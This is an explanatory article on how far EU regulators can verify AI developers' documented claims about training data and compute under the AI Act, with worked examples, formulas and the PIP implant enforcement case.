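# Can regulators verify what AI developers say about training under the EU AI Act?

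## What does the AI Act require, and what does it mean to verify a document?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until the end of 2030. It requires companies that develop AI to document how they did so, including what data they used for training. The company that must keep this documentation is called the provider. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition applies whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based.

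The provider also writes the documentation, so a regulator is reading the provider's own account of a process that ended months earlier inside the provider's data centre. Whether anyone else can check that account depends partly on what the law lets them inspect and partly on what evidence training leaves behind.

### How training works, and why the weights do not show it

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. To train the model, the developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to produce fluent prose. During training the developer saves copies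 of the weights, called checkpoints, mostly to avoid losing weeks of work in a crash. Another company can later continue training the finished weights on a smaller dataset of its own, which is called fine-tuning, or just tuning.

An inspector cannot open the finished file and read off what went in, because every step adds its small change to the same numbers and keeps no separate note of it:

final weights = starting weights + change 1 + change 2 + … + last change

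A bank balance has the same problem. Many combinations of deposits and withdrawals could produce a balance of €1,240, so nobody can work out the transactions from the balance alone.

A model's weights are too small to hold a full record of its training data. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while fifteen trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. Models can reproduce passages that appeared many times in their training data, and statistical tests can sometimes detect fainter traces. But most of the training text leaves no identifiable trace, so failing to find a trace of a book is weak evidence that the book was absent.

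The Italian data protection authority faced a version of this problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT from Italy over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the restrictions applied only to the service, while the data may already have become embedded in the model, which the restrictions did not cover.

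### Systems, models and their supervisors

The AI Act sets different duties for models and systems. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, which once powered it, is a model. Under Recital 97 (Future of Life Institute online copy), a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In the European Commission's reading, AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

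The line between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms and 43 of an AI model. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), and that everything else belongs to the system. This rule is also workable for checking documents, because it separates statements about how the parameters were produced from statements about the product around them.

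Article 11 covers high-risk systems, which are AI for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation is meant to "demonstrate" that the system meets the Act's requirements and to give authorities the information they need to assess whether it does.

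Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation and provide it on request, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

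An invented set of documents, the example file, makes the difference concrete. One company has built a 70-billion-parameter language model (the parameters are its weights). Another has built a CV-screening tool on top of it. Between them, their documents make six claims:

1. The model's training used 15 trillion tokens.
2. The only books in the training data were licensed ones.
3. The data contained no websites whose owners had opted out.
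4. The data contained no output from rival companies' models.
5. The second company tuned the CV tool on 40,000 job applications, 48% of them from women.
6. The CV tool changes its decision in under 1% of cases when someone rewords a CV.

The claims about the language model fall under Article 53 and are supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models. The two claims about the CV tool fall under Article 11 and are supervised by a national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body also assesses the system before sale. If the language model's provider had also built the CV tool, the AI Office would supervise both, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives it exclusive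 competence over systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

The CV tool's provider did not train the language model and knows about the licensed books only because another company told it. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the tool's provider will get. This helps the provider complete its own file, but an error in the other company's account can pass into that file without anyone at the provider having lied.

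### What applies now

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission powers to enforce the model rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 11, for sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 11, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

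The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. The rules for general-purpose AI models kept their dates. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So as of December 2026, the Commission can ask for the language model's file, but the CV tool's provider has another year before it must have an Article 11 file.

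Under the transitional rules on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules for it start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus recitals, one unit lawfully on the market in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A CV tool that went on sale to private employers in 2026 may therefore never need the documentation that Article 11 describes, even if it stays on sale for years.

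### Three levels of checking

Suppose the file does exist and an official has it on the desk. "Checking" it could mean three quite different things.

An official can check a document for completeness, consistency or truth. Checking for completeness means finding out whether the document exists and covers everything the law lists. Checking for consistency means comparing its parts with each other and with other records, such as invoices, licences and the published summary. Checking for truth means finding out whether its statements hold for the model that customers are using. Only the check for truth counts as verification here, because to verify a statement is to show, with evidence the provider does not control, that it is true of the model on the market.

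A restaurant fridge shows why a document can pass the first two checks and still be false. Many kitchens keep a sheet on the fridge door where staff write down the temperature twice a day. A food inspector arrives and finds every box filled in. The initials match the staff rota, and the one high reading falls on the same day as a repair bill. The sheet is complete and consistent. But a cook who forgot all week, and filled in the whole sheet on Sunday night with the rota and the repair bill in front of him, would have produced exactly the same thing. (He might well have produced a neater one.)

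The inspector can put her own thermometer in the fridge, but that only shows the temperature this afternoon, and the staff's sheet is about last Tuesday. To check Tuesday's temperature, she needs a record the staff could not have written themselves, such as one from a sealed temperature logger that was already running. If the kitchen has two fridges, she also needs to know that the logger was in the one holding the chicken.

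Training documents have all of these problems. Testing a finished model measures the model as it is today, but the provider's claim is about what happened during training. A provider could also show genuine, spotless records from one training run and sell the weights from another.

Consistency checks are still useful, but how useful depends on who wrote the records a document is checked against. Agreement between the technical documentation and the public summary shows little, since the same company wrote both. A licence contract in a publisher's own files is better evidence, though it can establish only that the provider bought the rights to certain books, not that it trained on those books and no others.

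The Act is ambiguous about which level of verification it requires. Providers must give the AI Office accurate information, and failing to do so can itself lead to fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Yet the same post advises providers to make sure that their documents are "complete, up to date, and internally consistent", which describes the first two levels. For copyright, the European Commission's *Recital 108* page says that the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and a public summary "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, and this one does not affect copyright enforcement under other laws. Still, it means that the Office is not expected to search the training data for unlicensed books,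 which it would have to do to test the second claim in the example file.

Article 53 empowers the Commission to set methods of measurement so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". It singles out the computing resources and energy used in training, but not the description of the data.

### Why "we did not use it" is the harder claim

In the fridge example, one trustworthy reading can settle the claim that the fridge was at 4 degrees at noon on Tuesday. But even a hundred good readings can't prove that it never went above 5 degrees all week, because it could have warmed up between them. A single reading of 9 degrees would be enough to refute that claim.

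Three of the six claims in the example file have this second form: no unlicensed books, no opted-out websites, and no output from rival models. Finding a particular book in the training data once is enough to show that it was there, but showing that no unlicensed book was there requires the entire dataset, a way to recognise every unlicensed book, and proof that this is the dataset the provider used, with nothing left out.

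Random sampling can miss a large amount of unlicensed text. Suppose an inspector draws 10,000 passages of equal length at random from the 15 trillion tokens and finds no unlicensed text. If the true share of unlicensed text were 0.03%, she would have had about a 95% chance of finding some, so she can be fairly confident that the share is lower. But 0.03% of 15 trillion tokens is 4.5 billion tokens, so the data could still contain up to about 45,000 unlicensed books of 100,000 tokens each. She could detect more with a larger sample, and much more by searching for a list of titles, but neither would help if the provider removed the books from the copy it gave her.

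Positive claims about training often imply negative ones. A provider that says "We trained on 15 trillion tokens" is also saying that it trained on no more than that, and the second claim is the one with legal consequences. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations for this model. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The provider would cross that line at about 24 trillion tokens, and evidence that it processed 15 trillion does not rule out another 9 trillion. Similarly, anyone with the file of the CV tool's 40,000 applications can count them and work out the share from women, but the count cannot show that the company used no others. A tester with access to the tool can check the claim about reworded CVs directly, because it concerns how the tool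 behaves now.

Even an honest provider may find it hard to know whether some negative claims are true. If a website owner opted out two months after the provider copied the site, whether the site counts as "opted out" depends on which date the claim refers to, and the document may not give that date. Text from rival models is all over the public web, usually without a label, so a provider that never queried a competitor's model could still have trained on plenty of its output and would have no reliable way of finding out.

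## What must developers write down about training?

The six claims in the example file would appear in three documents. The language model's provider keeps a confidential technical file for the authorities and publishes a summary of the training content on its website. The CV tool's provider also keeps a technical file. The Act specifies what each document must contain and who it is for. Providers have to describe the training data, but none of the documents has to include the data itself.

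### The CV tool's file

Annex IV of the Act lists what the file for a high-risk system must contain. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must describe how it developed the system, including any models it took from other companies and how it modified them. The CV tool's file must therefore mention the language model the tool is built on. The file must also list the computing resources the provider used and, "where relevant", include datasheets on the training data. A datasheet is a structured description of where the data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how people labelled it.

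Suppose the CV tool's provider bought 52,000 old applications from employers, removed duplicates and unreadable scans, and kept 40,000. Each application came with a label, "invited" or "rejected", recording what the employer's recruiters had decided. All of this belongs in the datasheet because it affects how to interpret claim 5. The 48% share of women might be true of the 40,000 applications kept but not of the 52,000 bought. And if the recruiters had turned away good female candidates, the tool would learn to do the same from the labels, however many women were in the data.

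Annex IV requires a version number for the system and a description of relevant changes, but it does not require developers to tie a figure like 48% to a particular version of the dataset. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation templates to fill such gaps, because they found that existing templates did not cover a system's whole life in the detail the Act requires. They recommend freezing each version of a document once it is written, so that people can later reconstruct how an old result was produced.

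The file must also contain the test procedures, the measures of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, the test logs, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Claim 6, on reworded CVs, would rest on one of these reports. The logs are the closest thing to raw evidence on the list. The signature gives the authority a name and a date, but it doesn't show that the signer ran the test properly, or ran it on the version now on sale.

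National authorities read this file, as do notified bodies for some products. Neither the employers who buy the tool nor the people whose CVs it screens receive the file.

### The language model's file

Annex XI lists what providers of general-purpose models must document. They must describe the type and origin of the data, how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, how many data points there were, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. They must also record the computing resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

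A provider can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted as adequate. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* turns Annex XI into a set of fields, many with a recommended length or a required precision. Providers indicate where the data came from by ticking boxes for sources such as web crawling, user data, public datasets and private datasets from third parties. The form recommends 300 words for explaining how the provider obtained and selected the data, which for the model in the example file has to cover some 60 terabytes of text. The recommended lengths for the five written answers about data total 1,400 words.

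The numbers are more demanding, at least in the AI Office's copy. The form has three kinds of reader, and they get different amounts of detail. With the public summary added, claim 1 would look like this to each of them:

| Reader | Training tokens | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 1.5 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| National authorities | 2 × 10^13 | 50 to 100 billion | 10^24 |
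| Companies building on the model | Nothing | 50 to 100 billion | Nothing |
| The public | "More than 10 trillion" | Nothing | Nothing |

These are minimums, and a provider may give more. But a national authority with only the minimum couldn't redo the calculation behind the last column. A figure of 2 × 10^13 tokens, to one significant figure, could mean anything from 15 to 25 trillion. With 50 to 100 billion weights, the total could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

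Companies that build on the model get their part of the form without having to ask. The AI Office must request its part and state a legal basis and a purpose, and national authorities go through the AI Office. The CV tool's provider would see how the model's provider had cleaned its data and which boxes it had ticked for the data's origin, but not the 300 words on how it had obtained and selected the data. The CV tool's provider can ask for more if it needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. Under the Code's Transparency Chapter, which AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces, the model's provider normally has 14 days to answer.

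The Code also requires providers to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and to keep the information "protected from unintended alterations". This should help prevent lost files and accidental edits. Deliberate changes are a bigger worry for a regulator, and an archive run by the provider gives little protection against them.

In one field of the form, the provider gives any available evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who has the weights can recompute the hash and compare the two to help check whether the documents belong to that model. For a model that runs only as an online service, the service's web address is enough, but the provider can replace the weights without changing the address.

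### The public summary

The public summary is the only one of the three documents that authors, website owners and researchers can read. Its format is compulsory, even for providers outside the Code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and sets a different level of detail for each source:

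| Source of the data | Required detail |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own web crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
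| User data | Yes or no, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, names of the models on the market that generated it, and information about any others |
| Anything else | Yes or no, and a description |

The provider also gives the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models on the market before August 2025, it may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, if it discloses and explains them.

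The list of domains covers only pages that the provider collected itself or paid someone to collect, so it is less useful to website owners than it looks. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. If a newspaper's articles reached the model through Common Crawl, the summary would name the archive but need not mention the newspaper's domain. Even for its own crawling, a provider can leave nine in ten domains off the list. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

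Open Future, a digital policy organisation, had proposed a stricter template with the Mozilla Foundation. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso objects to the final template's broad size ranges and to how little it requires providers to disclose about licensed data. She also finds the domain rule ambiguous. The top 10% must be representative "across all modalities", meaning text, images, audio and video, but the template doesn't say how to compare a gigabyte of video with a gigabyte of text. A provider could choose a measure that moves sites it would rather not name down the list. Warso also expects general descriptions to contain boilerplate, such as a sentence about "state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

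The Commission argues in its defence that the Act asks for a summary and protects trade secrets. It requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed. That makes sense for those rightsholders, but for a publisher without a contract, a "yes" in the licensing box shows only that the provider paid somebody. For claim 1, the criticism of the size ranges is hard to answer, since 15 trillion and 30 trillion tokens fall in the same range.

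### Who may write less

The open-source exemption doesn't cover the public summary, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. If the language model in the example file were open-source, its provider would still have to tick the summary's box for more than 10 trillion tokens, but would not have to keep the exact count on file for the AI Office.

The exemption is slightly circular because it ends once a model poses systemic risk. An open-source provider doesn't have to document how much computing power it used as long as the amount stays below a threshold. If the provider crosses that threshold, or learns that it will, it must notify the Commission, but the provider itself calculates the amount.

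Article 2(12), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts open-source AI systems from the Act, but not high-risk ones. The CV-screening tool would therefore still need its Annex IV file even if it were free and its code were public.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may write that file in a simplified way. The 2026 Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. The European Commission must produce a form for the simplified file, companies that choose this option must use it, and notified bodies must accept it. The answers can be shorter, but they must cover the same subjects listed in Annex IV. The amount of evidence regulators lose will depend on the form, and above all on whether it still requires the test logs.

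### Five types of claim

The items on these lists call for different kinds of evidence, so it helps to sort them by the type of claim they contain.

| Type of claim | Typical items | In the example file |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the data came from | Origin of the data, dataset names, crawled domains | Claim 2, in part |
| Quantity: how much there was | Tokens, operations, chip time, energy | Claims 1 and 5 |
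| Process: what the provider did | Selection, labelling, cleaning, opt-out measures | None |
| Exclusion: what was not there | Each "no" in the public summary | Claims 2, 3 and 4 |
| Measured result: how a test came out | Signed test reports | Claim 6 |

Half of the claims in the example file are exclusions, while the official forms mostly call for descriptions of process. For claim 3, on opted-out websites, the template has a box for the measures the provider took to respect opt-outs, but none for declaring that the data contained no material from those websites. A provider could truthfully write that its crawler obeyed every robots.txt file, which is where website owners tell crawlers to stay away. Its data could still contain an article from an opted-out newspaper if a blogger had pasted it into a post on a blog that had not opted out. Claim 3 would then be false on a strict reading, even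 though the provider had described its process accurately.

For claim 2, the provider can support "licensed" by ticking the licensing box and keeping the contracts, and "only" through the rest of the summary. A collection of pirated books would have to come under public datasets, other private datasets, crawling or the final category, so a provider that reports nothing of the kind in any of them has in effect made claim 2 in public. But a smaller dataset can contain many books without being named. A public dataset counts as large, and must be named, only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. If 10 trillion of the model's tokens came from public datasets, one with 300 billion tokens could go unnamed, enough for three million books of 100,000 tokens each. The provider would still have to describe its content in general terms, perhaps as "English-language prose".

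The synthetic-data box is narrower than claim 4. It covers text that the provider, or someone working for it, generated with another model for use in training. It doesn't cover stray chatbot answers from the web or the use of AI models to clean or label data, so a provider could correctly tick "no" even if claim 4 was false. A provider that deliberately generated training text with a rival's model would have to name that model.

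Claim 5 belongs in the CV tool's datasheet. Unlike Annex XI, Annex IV does not explicitly require the number of records, but the number of applications (40,000) and the share from women would normally count as main characteristics of the data.

### Claim 1 in numbers

Claims about quantities have an advantage over the others because they have to agree with each other. Training a model of a given size on 15 trillion tokens takes a certain amount of arithmetic, which requires a certain number of chips running for a certain time. The European Commission's July guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) give one formula for calculating the amount of arithmetic from model size and tokens, and another for calculating it from chips and time.

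The architecture-based estimate starts from the model and the data. It is the rule of thumb that gave 6.3 × 10^24 operations for claim 1:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

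With 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the compute estimate would be 1.26 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is over the threshold for systemic risk, so a provider could avoid the extra duties by understating its token count.

The formula works well for ordinary models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got a result about 6% below a detailed count. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, offers a closer comparison, because that model also has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The report gives a total of 6.74 × 10^24 operations, 7% above the formula's result. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

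The hardware-based estimate ignores the data and starts from the machines:

operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the model in the example file needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 45 days on a cluster of 4,096 chips. If the model were trained on 30 trillion tokens instead, it would need 8.8 million chip-hours, or 90 days on the same cluster.

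Suppose the provider claims 15 trillion tokens and its records show 4.4 million chip-hours. The two figures are consistent if the chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed. Training on 30 trillion tokens in the same chip-hours would have required 80%, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. The chip-hours therefore limit the possible token count, provided that they are genuine and the inspector knows which number format the chips used. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so in principle the same 4.4 million hours at 40% of the higher peak could cover 30 trillion tokens.

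The check is weaker in the other direction. A provider that trained on 30 trillion tokens could report its 8.8 million chip-hours honestly, claim 15 trillion tokens, and attribute the difference to 20% chip utilisation, which is low but can happen. Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. For this model, a gap of less than a factor of two would be enough to cross the threshold.

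It is even easier to falsify both numbers. If the provider halves the reported tokens and chip-hours, the file is consistent again. Erben and colleagues favour comparing the two estimates and think it would be easy to implement, but they acknowledge that it can't detect fraudulent reporting. The comparison will catch mistakes, such as a missing zero or a forgotten month of training, and it forces a dishonest provider to keep more numbers consistent. To detect the fraud, an inspector would need to get at least one of the numbers from someone other than the provider.

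The Commission's standard of accuracy is stricter than the check. A provider may use any method, as long as it believes the estimate is within 30% of the figure it reports, and it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If it reports 6.3 × 10^24, the true value can be between about 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. If it reports more than 7.7 × 10^24, or about 18 trillion tokens for this model, the margin extends past the threshold. A provider that reports half of what it used has broken the standard, but nobody can see this from its file.

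An honest provider also has to decide what to count. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk, the guidelines include nearly all computing that added to its capabilities, not just the main training run. If the provider generated private synthetic data, it counts the computing used to generate it, including the text it threw away. Say 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens came from the provider's own 70-billion-parameter model, and it kept one passage in ten. Generating 20 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, adds 2.8 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.1 × 10^24. The claim of 15 trillion training tokens is still true, but the model is now close enough to the threshold for the 30% margin to matter. Failed experiments, safety tests and synthetic data that anyone can download don't count.

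Energy consumption could be a third, independent check if it were read from an electricity meter. But the Act lets a provider that doesn't know its consumption estimate it from its computing resources, which means multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed wattage. If the chip-hours are false, the energy figure will be false by the same factor, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

These figures can be hard to reconcile even when developers report honestly. The Apertus developers reported about 6 million chip-hours for the main run, which they called an underestimate, and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. They calculated the electricity from a separate estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips at 560 watts each. An inspector who had only the 5 gigawatt-hours and the 560 watts would calculate 8.9 million chip-hours. At 40% of the H100's peak speed, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter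 model on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many tokens as Apertus used. The report on the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), gives 1.1 gigawatt-hours for the logged training runs and 5 when the rest of the development work is included.

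## Who checks the file of a high-risk system, and what may they open?

Nobody outside the company has to read the CV tool's file before employers start using the tool. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before sale, but a company that makes hiring software does this check itself. If anyone outside the company ever reads the file, the first will probably be an official who asks for it when the tool is already sorting applicants.

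### Two routes to the market

Article 43 determines who does the assessment. The first three rows below follow the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The last row follows the 2026 Omnibus, whose text in the Official Journal of the European Union rewrites the paragraph on regulated products and leaves the others unchanged.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
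| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip review by a notified body if it has followed certain European technical standards, called harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if the standards it followed also cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

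The CV tool belongs in the first row, so its provider follows what the Act calls internal control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page, the provider has three tasks. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data handling, complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that how it developed the tool and its arrangements for monitoring it after sale match that documentation.

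A conscientious provider would have someone count the 40,000 applications in the database and compare the share from women with the 48% in the datasheet. But Annex VI doesn't require that person to be independent of the team that built the tool, and nobody outside the company sees whether the count took place. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the tool and registers it in an EU database. The public can read a short description of the tool there, but not the file. If the provider later modifies the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment, which it again carries out itself.

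### What a notified body may open

A company that sells face-recognition software may have to go to a notified body. It can choose which one, though it must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out what the body may open, roughly in this order:

1. The body examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection.
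3. It may demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
4. It gets access to the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed, and it has given its reasons in a request.

If the CV tool had to take this route, the body could count the applications at step 2 and feed the tool reworded CVs at step 3. It would probably never reach step 4 and get access to the weights. Protecting the weights makes commercial sense, because they are easy to copy and may be the company's most valuable asset. But leaving them until last makes it harder to check whether the file describes the product. With access, the body could compute a hash of the weights in minutes. If it matched a hash recorded when the provider ran its tests, the body would know that the provider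 had tested the model it was selling. At step 3 the body could ask the provider for the hash, but it would have to trust the provider to compute it correctly.

A body that finds the training data inadequate must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining the CV tool could take little compute. If each job application is 1,000 tokens long, one pass through 40,000 of them on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 12 chip-hours. If the problem lay in the underlying language model, retraining would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, and a different company would have to do it.

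Annex VII also gives the body access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and requires periodic audits. Under the original Article 43, these powers did not apply to AI in regulated products. The 2026 Omnibus amendments made outside checking of these products stricter by adding those powers and an assessment of the provider's quality management system.

### Lessons from a breast implant factory

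For years, a notified body failed to detect that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was using industrial silicone in many of its breast implants. PIP's documentation described an approved medical-grade silicone gel, which was more expensive. The notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, by which time around 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

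Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the company was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15, 2017), the Court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or look at business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards other patients.

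The weakness of this rule is that the duty to look harder depends on a suspicion, and a good set of papers doesn't raise one. The EU has since changed the law for medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act does not go that far. Its audits must be periodic, but nothing requires them to be unannounced, and the body "may" carry out additional tests during them. *Schmitt* interpreted an older directive, so it doesn't settle what the AI Act demands. But a notified body that stuck to the documents and the provider's own datasets would have a reasonable argument that it had done its job. (If the AI is part of a medical device, the unannounced audits apply anyway.)

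PIP's fraud would also have been easier to catch than a false statement about training. A laboratory can identify the silicone in an implant, but nobody can examine a file of weights and find out that the provider tuned the model on 52,000 applications instead of 40,000. Business records therefore matter more for AI than they did for implants. The equivalents of PIP's invoices are the bills for computing time and the contracts under which employers supplied the applications. A notified body can ask for these as "further evidence", but Annex VII does not require it to.

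### What a national authority may open

After the CV tool goes on sale, the market surveillance authority can ask for the file. It can do so on its own initiative or after a complaint. The European Commission's *Article 74* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, again where relevant and as far as its task requires. For source code, meaning the programs the provider wrote, the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

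- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

The authority also has the general powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on market surveillance for products of all kinds. It can demand technical information, inspect without notice, and buy a product under a false identity to test it or take it apart. Side by side, the two kinds of checker have rather different keys:

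| What they want to see | Notified body, before sale | National authority, after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Datasets | If relevant and necessary | If relevant and necessary |
| The product under test | Yes | Yes, even under a false identity |
| Trained weights | As a last resort | Not named in Article 74 |
| Source code | Not named in Annex VII | As a last resort |
| Premises without notice | Not named in Annex VII | Yes |

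Article 74 lets authorities use a false identity remotely, so an official could open an account as an imaginary employer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in wording. The provider wouldn't know she was an inspector, so it couldn't give her a better version of the tool than other customers get. The results would be evidence about claim 6, on reworded CVs, that the provider doesn't control.

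Source code is less useful than its protection suggests. The tuning script might load a file with 40,000 applications and discard duplicates, which would support the datasheet. But the script can't show whether it is the one the company ran in March. The weights would be more informative. An authority could try to get them under its general power to demand technical information, though a provider could object that Article 74 doesn't mention them.

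For claim 5, the authority would ask for the applications themselves, which may no longer exist. The Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market, but this duty doesn't cover the datasets. Job applications are personal data, which data protection law requires companies to delete once they no longer need them. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that a provider uses to look for bias. Under Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, the provider must delete such data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These rules protect applicants, but an inspector with full access rights in 2030 might find that only the datasheet remains and that the evidence that the tool treated applicants fairly has been deleted.

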